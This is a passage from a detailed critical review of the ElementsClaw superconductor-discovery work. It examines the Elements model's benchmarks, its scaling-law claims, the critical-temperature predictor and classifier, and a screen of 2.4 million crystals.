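| LUMO energy (meV) | 8.9 | 12.2 (GotenNet) | 8.6 |
| Band gap (eV) | 0.151 | 0.156 (coGN) | 0.091 |
| Formation energy of perovskites (eV per unit cell) | 0.0274 | 0.0269 (coGN) | 0.026 |
| Refractive index | 0.294 | 0.271 (MODNet) | 0.249 |
| Metal or non-metal (score) | 0.963 | 0.952 (CGCNN) | Not tested |

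JMP-L has a lower error than Elements on all five tasks used to test both models. The largest difference is in the band gap (the energy an electron in a non-metal needs before it can carry current), where JMP-L's error is 40% lower. The two papers give the same Matbench band-gap scores for the older models coGN and MODNet, so the comparison looks fair. The refractive-index result is less informative because Elements' error varied by about 0.07 between subsets of the data, which is more than the difference between the models.

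The QM9 comparison needs a little more caution because Petersen and colleagues list JMP-L among the models that split QM9 into training and test molecules differently from most. Even so, it is hard to defend the supplement's statement that Elements was the first model to bring both orbital errors to 10 meV or below. JMP-L had reported 8.8 and 8.6 meV in 2023.

JMP-L's results on crystals are striking because its pretraining data contained no ordinary bulk crystals. It learned from small molecules and molecules on catalyst surfaces, while 85% of the structures used for Elements were crystals. Elements' additional parameters and more relevant data did not ensure better predictions here. The fine-tuning settings may explain some of the difference, but neither paper tests this.

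Li and colleagues say they chose the four Matbench tasks for their relevance to superconductivity. Separating metals from non-metals is clearly relevant, since non-metals rarely superconduct. The perovskite task is less clearly so. The team justifies it by the similar structure of cuprates, but cuprates are among the materials their training data describes badly. They left out Matbench's test on phonons, even though these crystal vibrations bind electron pairs in conventional superconductors. Shoghi and colleagues did include that test and reduced the best previous error from 29.7 to 20.6 cm⁻¹, a unit of vibration frequency.

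Another 14 tasks test predictions of energies and forces in systems ranging from pure metals to water and drug-like molecules. They come from the datasets published with DPA-2, another large atomic model. Elements predicted energies more accurately than all six competitors on nine of the 14 datasets and tied for the best result on one. It came behind DPA-2 on copper and water, and behind a model called Allegro on tungsten.

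Its worst result was on a set of ferroelectrics, crystals with a built-in electric polarisation that a field can reverse. Its energy error there was 2.7 meV per atom, the highest of the seven models and more than four times DPA-2's 0.6. The supplement describes the model's shortfalls on datasets like this as "marginal", which is wrong in this case.

Elements did better on forces, with the lowest error on 13 of the 14 datasets. According to the main text, it had the highest accuracy in every category, but on the Cluster-P dataset the older network GemNet-OC had an error of 69.6 meV per ångström, against 78.6 for Elements. The force error for Elements on vanadium also looks oddly low, at 8.4 compared with 47.4 for the next-best model. Elements beat that same model by only 20% on titanium and 13% on tungsten. It may be particularly good on vanadium, but the figure could also be a misprint.

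In the last two tasks, a model predicts a crystal's structure from its chemical formula. On MP-20, where unit cells have at most 20 atoms, Elements recovered 66.4% of the test structures, compared with 64.35% for CrysBFN, the best earlier method. On MPTS-52, which has larger cells, it recovered 24.95%, compared with 22.71% for CrystalFlow, the best earlier method there. The gain is about two percentage points on each test. The paper emphasises that the MPTS-52 score is twice that of DiffCSP, an older method on which the team built their generator.

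Elements may also have had an advantage on these two tests. The test crystals come from the Materials Project, as does part of the pretraining collection, and NOMAD and Alexandria probably contain many of the same compounds. If the test crystals were in the collection, Elements had already been trained to restore them from distorted versions. The paper describes no step to remove such overlaps. Shoghi and colleagues checked for a similar overlap between their pretraining molecules and QM9 and found that removing the shared molecules made almost no difference. The same may be true for crystals, but a gain of two percentage points is small enough for the overlap to matter.

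When the paper appeared in April 2026, other researchers were already working at the same scale, as the title of *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) indicates. In October, Petersen and colleagues used a very different approach and reported state-of-the-art results on QM9 and highly competitive ones on Matbench. Their network, which uses the newer EquiformerV3 design, is given part of a structure and predicts its own internal description of the rest. Pretraining used about 19 million molecules and 1.7 million crystals and required no energies or forces.

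### What more data, more parameters and pretraining contribute

The team also tested which parts of the method matter, mostly by training small versions of Elements on samples of OMat24. A 28-million-parameter version trained only on distorted crystals had an energy error of 21.61 meV. Adding distorted molecules reduced it to 21.12, adding stable crystals to 19.30, and adding both to 19.00. The stable crystals helped most even though they came without energy values, which suggests that learning to remove noise also improves energy predictions. Some of the gain might come from a larger training set, since the paper does not say whether the total number of structures stayed the same.

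Larger versions did better too. With 500,000 training structures, the error fell steadily as the number of parameters grew:

| Parameters (millions) | 28 | 79 | 147 | 312 | 544 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 21.61 | 18.18 | 15.48 | 14.59 | 13.39 |

Li and colleagues summarise such results as scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a fixed power of some resource. The exponents are −0.164 for parameters, −0.51 for data and −0.252 for computing power, so doubling each should cut the loss by about 11%, 30% and 16% respectively. The team argues that the curves show no sign of levelling off, and uses them to justify training a billion parameters on 125 million structures.

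The figures for data do not support this argument well. The supplement lists only three dataset sizes, all with the 28-million-parameter version. Doubling the data from 250,000 to 500,000 structures reduced the error by 42%, from 36.97 to 21.61 meV. Doubling it again to one million reduced the error by only 16%, to 18.25 meV. The improvement was already slowing, and the exponent of −0.51 is an average of the steep first drop and the much shallower second one.

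The difference becomes large when the law is extended to the full collection, which is 125 times bigger than the largest sample in that test. An exponent of −0.51 implies that the error would fall to about a twelfth, while the exponent from the last doubling alone, about −0.24, implies that it would fall only to about a third. The published tables stop at 544 million parameters and one million structures, so it isn't clear from them which estimate is closer for the finished model. It is also unclear how far exponents measured on one atomic model apply to others, a question that *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) addresses.

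The evidence for pretraining itself is much stronger. On a band-gap test from the materials database JARVIS, the full billion-parameter network had an error of 0.21 eV when the team trained it from scratch. That was only slightly better than the 28-million-parameter version (0.24 eV) and much worse than PotNet, the best earlier model (0.127 eV). Pretraining cut the large network's error to 0.09 eV. Shoghi and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 tasks, where pretraining reduced their large network's errors by 59% on average. Without pretraining, that network did 8% worse than their small one, which suggests it was overfitting the limited data.

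## Predicting the critical temperature of a crystal

Elements-T, the agent's tool for predicting critical temperatures, was trained on calculated temperatures rather than measured ones. The last step of each calculation used a formula that physicists have relied on for half a century.

### The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula

William McMillan published the first version of the formula in 1968, and Philip Allen and Robert Dynes revised it in 1975. Li and colleagues print it in this form:

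T_c = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

T_c is the critical temperature, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. λ is the electron–phonon coupling, which has no unit.

The logarithmic average phonon frequency, ω_log, is a typical frequency of the vibrations. The average gives more weight to vibrations that affect the electrons strongly, and uses the logarithms of the frequencies so that a few very fast vibrations do not dominate. Physicists express it in kelvin, as the temperature with the same energy. For example, 200 K corresponds to about 4.2 trillion vibrations per second.

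The third quantity, μ*, is the Coulomb pseudopotential, which represents the electric repulsion between electrons. It is small because the two electrons in a pair pass the same spot at different times, so they largely avoid each other. It is hard to calculate, so most researchers choose a value instead. Li and colleagues use 0.10. The constants 1.2, 1.04 and 0.62 come from fitting the formula to more detailed calculations.

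For a crystal with λ = 0.70, ω_log = 200 K and μ* = 0.10, the top of the fraction is 1.04 × 1.70 = 1.768, and the bottom is 0.70 − 0.10 × 1.434 = 0.557. Their ratio is 3.18, and e to the power −3.18 is 0.0417. Multiplying this by 200/1.2 gives a critical temperature of about 7.0 K, close to that of the best compound the team made.

Because λ is inside the exponential, small changes in it have large effects. With the other two values fixed, the formula gives:

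| λ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature (K) | 0.1 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 22.8 |

Elements-T also predicts λ, with an average error of 0.08. An error of that size would change the 7.0 K in the example to about 5.0 K or 8.9 K. The result also depends on the choice of μ*. A value of 0.09 gives 7.5 K, and 0.13, which many physicists use for metals such as zirconium and rhenium, gives 5.3 K. Two groups that agree on everything about a crystal's vibrations could therefore publish critical temperatures that differ by about 2 K because they chose different values of μ*.

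The formula approximates Eliashberg theory, a fuller account of conventional superconductors whose equations researchers have to solve numerically. *Functional Form of the Superconducting Critical Temperature from Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Allen and Dynes tested the formula on superconductors with critical temperatures below 10 K. All four new compounds are in that range. The formula works less well for materials whose coupling is concentrated in two-dimensional layers, because λ is an average over all directions.

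### The crystals Elements-T learned from

The critical temperatures in the training data belong to 1,227 crystals from JARVIS, a database of DFT calculations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Designing High-Tc Superconductors with BCS-inspired Screening, Density Functional Theory and Deep-learning* (2022) introduced this set of temperatures. Computing the coupling for every crystal in JARVIS would have taken too long, so the researchers first looked for two signs of conventional superconductivity that were quicker to compute. One was a high Debye temperature, which means that the crystal is stiff and vibrates quickly. The other was a large number of electron states at the Fermi level, the energy at which electrons in a metal can form pairs.

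*AtomBench* (2025), which uses the same data to test crystal generators, reports that 5,618 of 55,723 structures had a Debye temperature above 300 K, and 1,736 of those also had enough electron states. Keeping only crystals with five or fewer atoms in the smallest possible unit cell left 1,058. The collection has presumably since grown to the 1,227 that Li and colleagues used.

If the later additions follow the same rules, none of the four announced compounds could have been in this collection. HfZrRe4 has six atoms in its formula alone, and Hf21Re25 has 46. The stiffness test also excludes many soft, heavy metals, such as pure hafnium, which has a Debye temperature of about 250 K. Elements-T therefore had to extrapolate from small, stiff crystals to larger ones made of heavier atoms. Its pretraining should help, although it did not cover superconductivity.

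The JARVIS researchers also kept their calculations deliberately rough. They sampled the vibrations on a grid sometimes as coarse as 2 × 2 × 2 points, while Li and colleagues used 4 × 4 × 4 for Zr2VRe3, and they set μ* to 0.09 instead of 0.10. These choices let them process a thousand crystals, but a network that reproduced the results perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

A second dataset, from a search for conventional superconductors by Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques, contributes 8,241 structures with computed values of λ and ω_log, almost seven times as many structures as the first. A third, also from JARVIS, covers the band gap, electrical and thermal conductivity, and Seebeck coefficient (the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference across a material) of ordinary materials. These properties depend on the electrons near the Fermi level, as superconductivity does, and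 DFT can calculate them with much less computation.

### Ten predictions from one network

Elements-T predicts ten numbers for every crystal: the critical temperature, λ, ω_log, the band gap, and, for each of the two types of charge carrier, the Seebeck coefficient and the two conductivities. Predicting all ten together is meant to make the shared layers learn features that are useful for all of them, so that the plentiful data on conductivity and coupling improve the predictions of critical temperature, for which data are scarce.

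Most crystals in the training data have only some of these labels. The program fills the gaps with zeros to keep every list the same length, then leaves those entries out when it calculates the loss. Without this masking, the network would treat a missing critical temperature as zero and learn that most crystals do not superconduct.

Li and colleagues started from the part of Elements that predicts energy and replaced only its last layer, with one that produces ten outputs. They trained the model for 400 passes through the data. The loss gives the critical temperature a weight of 20, λ and the band gap a weight of 5 each, and everything else a weight of 1.

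They also had to change how the network combines its results for individual atoms. For energy, it calculates a contribution from each atom and adds them up, which is correct because twice as much material has twice the energy. Critical temperature does not work like that. The same crystal can be described with a unit cell of six atoms or a doubled cell of twelve, and a sum would turn 7 K into 14 K. Elements-T instead takes the average over the atoms:

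T_c = (1/N) × (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)

Here N is the number of atoms in the cell and y is the network's output for each atom. These individual outputs have no physical meaning, since a single atom cannot superconduct.

Li and colleagues credit the joint training with significantly improving the predicted critical temperatures. That is plausible, but their tests on computed temperatures do not include a version trained on critical temperature alone, so we cannot tell from them how much the other nine properties contributed.

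### An average error of 1 K, compared with calculations

The team set aside a random fifth of the critical-temperature data and compared three versions of the network on it. That fifth is about 245 crystals if all the data came from the JARVIS collection. All figures are mean absolute errors. The paper gives no unit for ω_log, but it is presumably kelvin.

| Version | λ | ω_log | Critical temperature, predicted directly (K) | Critical temperature, from the formula (K) |
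|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million parameters, no pretraining | 0.13 | 29.8 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 1 billion parameters, no pretraining | 0.11 | 26.2 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 1 billion parameters, pretrained | 0.08 | 23.8 | 0.98 | 1.16 |

Making the network larger cut the direct error by 21%, and pretraining cut it by another 22%. On the band-gap test described earlier, size alone had helped much less. The main text gives the final error as 0.992 K instead of 0.98 K, but the difference is negligible.

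The last column comes from putting the network's own λ and ω_log into the McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula. In all three versions, this was less accurate than predicting the temperature directly, probably because the formula's exponential magnifies errors in λ. By contrast, *Recent progress in the JARVIS infrastructure for next-generation data-driven materials design* (2023) argues that learning the underlying physical quantities can help when data are scarce, and reports an average error of 1.77 K for ALIGNN, a network that used the formula. Elements-T also learns those quantities, which may be why it no longer needs the formula. Its error of 1.16 K is lower than ALIGNN's, but the two tests used different crystals.

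Elements-T's predictions have an R² of 0.816, meaning that their squared error is about 82% lower than if it had guessed the average critical temperature every time. This is a good result for a network with so few labels, but the test was fairly easy. With a random split, a crystal used for testing can have close relatives in the training set, such as the same structure with one element swapped for its neighbour in the periodic table. The paper also describes only a training set and a validation set for this task. If the team used the validation set both to choose settings and to report the error, the error on new crystals would be somewhat higher.

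Accuracy was highest for cubic crystals and slightly lower for the least symmetrical ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses symmetry. A simpler explanation is that crystals with five or fewer atoms per cell tend to be highly symmetrical, so the network was trained on more highly symmetrical crystals.

The 0.98 K is an average error, so many individual errors are larger, although press reports claimed that the system predicts critical temperatures "within 1 K". More importantly, the error is measured against DFT results. It shows that Elements-T can usually replace a calculation that takes days, which is useful, but not how close that calculation comes to a laboratory measurement.

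### Accuracy on measured temperatures

Li and colleagues ran a separate test on SuperCon3D, which contains measured critical temperatures. *Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* (2024) describes how Chen, Peng and colleagues built the dataset. They reduced SuperCon's 33,000 records to 11,949 distinct superconductors and looked for each one among 208,425 entries in ICSD, a database of crystal structures from experiments. (The ElementsClaw supplement wrongly names the Materials Project as the source of the structures.) The researchers matched entries by composition, and when several structures had the same composition, they chose between them using the symmetry and cell dimensions in the original publications. After they added some hydrogen-rich superconductors from the literature, the dataset had 1,578 entries. Of these, 1,017 are ordered crystals, according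 to *Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025), which fine-tunes another pair of pretrained networks on them.

For this test, the team trained a new version of Elements on the measured temperatures. They divided the ordered crystals into ten parts and used each part once as the test set. The average error was 0.732 on a logarithmic scale. It fell to 0.703, with an R² of 0.548, when the team also trained the network to predict the DFT-computed temperatures.

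Because the error of 0.703 is logarithmic, it corresponds to a factor by which predictions are typically wrong. That factor is 2.0 if the logarithm is natural and 5 if the base is 10. With a factor of 2.0, a crystal predicted to superconduct at 10 K might really do so at 5 K or 20 K. Neither paper specifies the base, but the R² suggests that the logarithm is natural. An average error of 0.7 and an R² of 0.55 imply that the logarithms of the measured temperatures have a standard deviation of about 1.3. In base 10, the middle two-thirds of the superconductors would then range from about 0.3 K to 120 K. With natural logarithms, they would range from about 2 K to 28 K, which is far more realistic.

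Li and colleagues compared Elements with seven other neural networks, whose errors ranged from 0.755 to 0.891, and concluded that it was the best. Five of those seven results are identical to ones that Chen and colleagues had published. But the table in which they appeared also contained better results, which the ElementsClaw paper leaves out:

| Method | Average error (log) | Typical factor | R² |
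|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, using structure | 0.578 | 1.8 | 0.827 |
| SODNet | 0.622 | 1.9 | 0.595 |
| Support vector machine, using only the formula | 0.632 | 1.9 | 0.801 |
| Elements, with DFT temperatures | 0.703 | 2.0 | 0.548 |
| Elements, without them | 0.732 | 2.1 | 0.505 |
| Matformer | 0.748 | 2.1 | 0.570 |
| ALIGNN | 0.755 | 2.1 | 0.479 |
| SchNet | 0.891 | 2.4 | 0.401 |

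SODNet is the network that Chen and colleagues designed for this dataset, using ideas from Equiformer, the ancestor of Elements' design. A support vector machine is a much older and simpler method that runs on an ordinary computer. On these figures, it beat a billion-parameter network even when given only the chemical formula. Wenbing Huang, who supervised the work on ElementsClaw, and his co-author Rui Jiao also co-wrote the SuperCon3D paper, so the team almost certainly knew about these results.

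The ranking is still less certain than the table suggests. Each test set has only about 100 crystals, and the error varied from one test set to the next by about 0.11 for SODNet and the better support vector machine, and by 0.075 for Elements. The paper calls the gain from adding the DFT temperatures significant, but the same uncertainty applies to it and to Elements' lead over ALIGNN. The R² values of the support vector machines are also strangely high for their average errors, which suggests that the borrowed code behind them calculated something slightly differently.

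None of this directly tests the version of the tool that the agent uses, which was trained only on calculations. The supplement allows a rough check of that version, because it lists predicted and measured temperatures for the 66 known superconductors missing from SuperCon3D. Only seven of the 66 predictions are within 1 K of the measured value. The average logarithmic error is 0.68, again a factor of about two.

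Some predictions on the list are very good. Elements-T gave 14.6 K for niobium nitride, against a measured 13.7 K. Others are far off, such as 33.8 K for a form of molybdenum nitride that superconducts at 5 K, and 21.3 K for a compound of strontium and carbon that superconducts at 1.6 K. Fifty of the 66 predictions are too high, partly because the list includes only materials with a predicted temperature above 4 K, which favours overestimates. The same bias affects any new candidate that the agent picks for its high prediction, and all four of the announced compounds had lower critical temperatures than predicted. A tool with errors of this size can still help researchers decide which crystals to examine first, but its predictions should not be treated as forecasts of the measured temperature.

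### What the calculations leave out

Some of these errors come from physics that is missing from the training data, so a larger network would not remove them.

Magnetism is the clearest case. The two electrons in a conventional pair have opposite spins, so they act like tiny magnets pointing in opposite directions. A magnetic atom affects them differently and can break the pair. The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula has no term for this effect. Elements-T predicted a critical temperature of 11.1 K for Zr2VRe3, and the team's DFT calculation also suggested that it would superconduct, but the bulk of the sample did not. The team believes magnetic vanadium atoms are to blame. If so, the network reproduced DFT correctly, and the error was in DFT. This explanation is uncertain because Zr4VRe7 superconducts even though it also contains vanadium, in half the proportion. The supplement also mentions imperfect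 samples as a possible reason for such a gap between theory and experiment.

A second problem is strong correlation between electrons, which makes standard DFT fail in cuprates. DFT can predict that the parent compounds of some cuprates are metals when they are insulators, and any λ calculated from the wrong electronic structure is unreliable.

Unconventional pairing would remain a difficulty even if DFT described the electrons perfectly. The formula assumes that vibrations hold the pairs together. If something else does, λ is the wrong quantity to calculate, and a material with a low λ could still have a high critical temperature. Elements-T would tend to reject such a material, and the agent would not reconsider it.

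Training on measured temperatures avoids the need for a theory, since the network only has to find patterns. SuperCon3D suits this approach in one respect, because it contains many cuprates, which make oxygen and copper two of its most common elements. When Chen and colleagues used SODNet to search ICSD, it predicted 60 K for the cuprate Ba2CuO3, which is sensible because a close relative with slightly more oxygen superconducts at about 70 K. But it also predicted 161 K for a simple alloy of barium and calcium, far above anything known for an ordinary alloy at normal pressure. Without physical theory to constrain it, a network trained on about 1,500 examples can make large errors on materials unlike those examples.

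Elements-T also cannot represent disorder, because its input assigns exactly one element to each position in the crystal. SODNet represents a position shared by several elements as a weighted blend of them. Training it on disordered crystals as well as ordered ones reduced its error on the ordered ones from 0.622 to 0.584, so leaving disordered superconductors out of the training data probably makes predictions somewhat less accurate even for ordered crystals.

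## The classifier and the screen of 2.4 million crystals

Elements-T alone does not reliably identify which materials superconduct. It predicted a critical temperature above 4 K for all 543 materials that the team could label from the literature, but only 158 (29%) were known superconductors. The share rose with the predicted temperature, from 15.9% among the lowest predictions to 72.4% among those above 15 K. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second tool, Elements-C, to separate superconductors from other materials.

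### Training on 543 materials

A language model extracted the labels from papers, and people checked every material it marked as a superconductor. The "non-superconductor" label is less certain, because nobody can cool a sample to absolute zero and a negative result only covers the temperatures that a laboratory reached. One of the 158 superconductors, LaBe13, has a critical temperature of 0.6 K, which many routine measurements would miss.

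Laboratories often publish slightly different cell dimensions or atomic positions for the same compound, because their samples and instruments differ. Li and colleagues kept each distinct version as a separate entry, giving 3,164 entries for 543 materials. Superconductors appear about seven times each on average, and non-superconductors about five. These variants help the network learn that a slightly larger cell does not change a material's classification, but they add no new compounds.

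They also create a risk of leakage, in which a network does well on a test because the answers were in its training data. If one version of niobium carbide were in the training set and another in the test set, the network would only have to recognise the compound. The team prevented this by first splitting the original structures about 9:1 into training and test sets, then putting all versions of each structure in the same set.

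| | Superconductors | Non-superconductors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original materials | 158 | 385 | 543 |
| Training entries | 983 | 1,865 | 2,848 |
| Validation entries | 155 | 161 | 316 |

For each entry, Elements-C produces a probability p that the material superconducts. Training reduces a quantity called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(p) for a superconductor, and −ln(1 − p) for a non-superconductor

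When the classifier gives a material a 0.986 probability of being a superconductor, the prediction adds 0.014 to the loss if the material is one and 4.3, about 300 times as much, if it is not. Training therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The team ran 20 passes through the data and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the validation entries.

### What an AUC of 0.996 means

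A classifier labels a material a superconductor if its score is above a cutoff, such as 0.5. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but misses more superconductors. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of superconductors the classifier accepts against the share of non-superconductors it accepts, at every cutoff.

AUC, the area under that curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen superconductor scores higher than a randomly chosen non-superconductor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The validation set contains 155 × 161 = 24,955 such pairs, so the reported AUC of 0.996 means that Elements-C ranked about 100 of them in the wrong order.

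The confusion matrix counts the right and wrong answers at a single cutoff:

| | Really a superconductor | Really a non-superconductor |
|---|---|---|
| Elements-C says yes | 153 | 7 |
| Elements-C says no | 2 | 154 |

The classifier found 153 of the 155 superconducting entries, a recall of 98.7%. It labeled 160 entries as superconducting, and 153 of those were correct, a precision of 95.6%. 赵 reported the AUC as the model's score for judging whether a material superconducts, without saying what the model was tested on.

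### Why the score is less impressive than it looks

The 316 validation entries are versions of only about 54 materials, a tenth of the original 543. If the team took a tenth of each group, about 16 of those materials were superconductors, so the test was small. A classifier that misses one superconductor in six would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right. The nine errors are also hard to interpret, because all seven false alarms could be versions of one compound.

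The split by structure also puts closely related compounds in both the training and validation sets. Niobium carbide and tantalum carbide, for example, have the same crystal structure and similar critical temperatures, 11.8 K and 10.3 K. A network trained on one should have little trouble classifying the other. The team also used the validation set to choose the final version of the network, so the score is probably a little higher than it would be on data they hadn't used.

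Some of the non-superconductors may have been easy to spot. The language model's instructions allowed it to rule out certain oxides, fluorides and salts as obvious insulators by chemical rules alone. The paper does not state how many of the 385 were ruled out this way. A much simpler program that reads only the chemical formula might also separate many salts from metals, and a program of that kind had predicted measured critical temperatures better than Elements. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for the classifier, so it's unclear how much the billion parameters contribute.

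All 543 materials had also passed the 4 K filter of Elements-T, so the AUC doesn't measure how Elements-C would perform on the roughly 98% of crystals that the filter rejects. This limitation matters less because the agent only accepts materials that pass both tools.

A bigger problem is that precision depends on how common superconductors are among the crystals being tested. They made up 49% of the validation entries. Suppose that Elements-C always finds 98.7% of the superconductors and wrongly accepts 4.3% of the others (7 out of 161), as it did there. Its precision would then change as follows:

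| Superconductors among the crystals tested | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 49% | 96% |
| 29% | 90% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 2% | 32% |

The 29% row matches the labelled materials as a whole. Nobody knows which row applies to millions of crystals, most of which have never been made. The supplement's statement that accepted candidates have a "remarkably high probability" of being real superconductors is justified only if superconductors are about as common among those crystals as in the validation set.

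The laboratory results also give reason for caution about Elements-C. It gave Zr2VRe3 a probability of 0.986, level with Hf21Re25, but the bulk of the Zr2VRe3 sample did not superconduct. The supplement cites this failure as evidence for Elements-C, on the grounds that a model trained on real experiments can correct the idealised calculations. But Elements-C made the same mistake as the calculations here.

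### From 981 unverified materials to 53

The first practical use of Elements-C was to sort the 981 materials whose status was unresolved in the literature. It accepted 314 of them. On the agent's map of the 981, compounds containing non-metals such as oxygen and nitrogen dominated the upper left, where the classifier rejected most materials, while metallic compounds filled the lower right, where it accepted most. The map does not include crystal structure, so the clean division suggests that the formula alone explains much of the classifier's behaviour.

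The user's filters for known, toxic, radioactive and impractical materials reduced the 314 to 139. The last filter, which checked the remaining entries against the Materials Project, removed another 86, more than any other step. To pass, entries from the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS) needed a match that the Materials Project lists as experimentally observed, while entries from the kagome database had to meet the limits on formation energy and energy above hull. The check is a sensible way to save laboratory time, but it also discards real compounds that are missing from the Materials Project.

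The 53 survivors had predicted critical temperatures from 4.1 to 13.3 K. These are the seven with the highest confidence, and the one with the lowest:

| Compound | Confidence | Predicted critical temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Hf21Re25 | 0.986 | 6.9 |
| Zr2VRe3 | 0.986 | 11.1 |
| Zr21Re25 | 0.984 | 8.2 |
| TbSi2 | 0.978 | 7.6 |
| Nb5N6 | 0.977 | 13.3 |
| Nb2Al | 0.972 | 5.3 |
| Y2CoRu3 | 0.972 | 4.2 |
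| MoS2 | 0.527 | 5.4 |

MoS2 is a semiconductor in its ordinary form, so the low confidence is reassuring. TbSi2 is more worrying, because terbium atoms are strongly magnetic. Fourteen of the 53 candidates contain terbium or another rare earth that is usually magnetic in metals (praseodymium, neodymium, dysprosium, holmium or thulium). Some compounds of these elements do superconduct. But if magnetic vanadium was the problem in Zr2VRe3, these 14 candidates have the same weakness, and training Elements-C on measured results has not fixed it.

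### Four formulas on both lists

The supplement describes the 53 as materials not previously reported to superconduct. But NbRu, TaRu, TaBRu and BW also appear in its list of known superconductors that were missing from SuperCon3D.

| Formula | Measured critical temperature of the known superconductor (K) | Prediction for the known superconductor (K) | Prediction for the new candidate (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
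| NbRu | 4.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| TaRu | 2.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| TaBRu | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| BW | 4.3 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The differing predictions suggest different crystal forms, but the published tables are not enough to confirm or rule this out. The list of known superconductors includes the space group (a label for the crystal's symmetry) of each entry, but the list of 53 does not.

For BW, a compound of boron and tungsten, different forms are the likely explanation. The known superconductor is the high-temperature form, which has the space group Cmcm. The agent had removed high-temperature phases from the candidates, which would leave the other common form. NbRu and TaRu also change structure as they cool, so a second form is plausible for them.

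Some of the pairs may instead be the same form with slightly different published measurements, and the language model may have missed the match. It had already missed a match for BW, a known superconductor, because the paper and the database used different unit cells for the same crystal. The small difference between the two NbRu predictions would fit this explanation. None of the four went on to the laboratory, so the overlap doesn't affect the announced compounds. But it means that "not previously reported" applies at best to the crystal form, not to the formula.

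### The choice of Hf21Re25 and the two rhenium systems

The agent recommended Hf21Re25, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25, which have the three highest confidences among all 53 candidates. The user's restriction to compounds of zirconium or rhenium, and the agent's weak argument for rhenium, therefore did not affect the recommendation.

The ranking still deserves some caution, because Zr21Re25 in third place and TbSi2 in fourth differ by only 0.006. Ranking by predicted critical temperature would have put Nb5N6 first and Hf21Re25 seventeenth.

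Zr21Re25 had a higher predicted temperature than Hf21Re25, but a 1986 crystallography paper had linked it to synthesis difficulties, so the team made Hf21Re25 instead. MPDS already listed Hf21Re25 as a crystal that someone had made, so the prediction concerned only its superconductivity. 赵 called it a fish that had slipped through the net (漏网之鱼). This kind of discovery is the easiest for a tool like Elements-C because the compound is already known to exist.

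The two systems that the team explored next came from these three compounds. Zirconium–vanadium–rhenium came from Zr2VRe3. Hafnium–zirconium–rhenium combines the elements of Hf21Re25 and Zr21Re25, although neither compound contains all three. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike chemically that one can usually replace the other in a crystal, so mixtures of them were natural to try. The agent also found four known superconductors in the databases, HfRe2, ZrRe2, Hf5Re24 and Zr5Re24, which are a better reason for choosing this system than differences in the third decimal place of the classifier's scores.

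### Screening 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours

After the first laboratory results, the team ran Elements-T and Elements-C on 2.4 million equilibrium crystals from the collection used to pretrain Elements. This took 28 hours on an H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, or about 24 crystals a second. That excludes training the networks, which takes far longer but only has to be done once, so anyone with a single H20 could repeat the screen in about the same time.

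The source of the 2.4 million figure is unclear. The paper describes it as all the equilibrium crystals in the pretraining collection, but elsewhere gives their number as 5.75 million. The team may have left out the 3.3 million from the NOMAD database, which would leave about 2.45 million. Removing duplicates could have had a similar effect.

The screen produced 68,000 candidates, or 2.8% of the crystals. The paper and the conference abstract, *ElementsClaw*, both call them "high-confidence", which the agent defines as a predicted critical temperature above 4 K and a confidence above 0.5. MoS2 met this standard with a confidence of 0.527. Of the 53 earlier candidates, 29 would remain at a confidence cutoff of 0.9, but neither document reports how many of the 68,000 would.

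Crystals in the large collection passed both tools four times as often as those in the first search, where roughly 480 of 72,000 passed (about 0.7%), counting the known superconductors. This may be because the large collection includes many metallic compounds that researchers proposed by swapping elements in known crystals, while MPDS contains many oxides and minerals. But the tools may also give more false alarms on crystals unlike any in their training data. Li and colleagues publish no test that could separate the two explanations.

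The 68,000 are also less certain to be stable than the structures the agent generates itself, because the team applied looser limits to several of the source databases. Some of the 68,000 would therefore fail the agent's own test.

### What the 68,000 can be compared with

Press reports compare the 68,000 candidates with the roughly 2,000 ordered crystals in SuperCon. This compares predictions with measurements, and the two lists were compiled in very different ways. The 68,000 presumably include known superconductors, since the paper mentions no step to remove them. They may also include the same compound several times, because the source databases overlap. The pool also contains families of near-identical crystals, such as Zr3ScRe8, ZrScRe4 and ZrSc3Re8, which count as three candidates but differ only in the proportion of scandium to zirconium.

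In the first search, filters for known materials, duplicates, toxicity and stability cut the candidates from 314 to 53. Li and colleagues describe no equivalent filtering of the 68,000. The closest step was to leave compounds containing hydrogen or boron out of a gallery of the 49 candidates with the highest predicted critical temperatures. A fairer comparison with SuperCon would use the number of distinct compounds that pass such filters, multiplied by the fraction that superconduct when made.

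That fraction is unknown. Across the whole project, the team made seven compounds that the agent predicted would superconduct, and six of them did. This success rate shouldn't be applied to the pool, because all seven are rhenium compounds from closely related systems and the team picked them carefully. Making a few dozen candidates chosen at random from the 68,000 would give a much better estimate, but it would be expensive and many of the samples would probably be uninteresting.

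### How the team picked Zr3ScRe8

In addition to considering the candidates' scores, the team applied two criteria drawn from its earlier successes. The crystal had to keep their hexagonal framework (space group P6/mmm), and any new element had to leave the rhenium positions unchanged.

The formulas suggest why the second criterion made sense. Each compound in this family has one atom of zirconium, hafnium or scandium for every two on the rhenium sites, provided that vanadium counts as a replacement for rhenium. On that reading, the results line up neatly:

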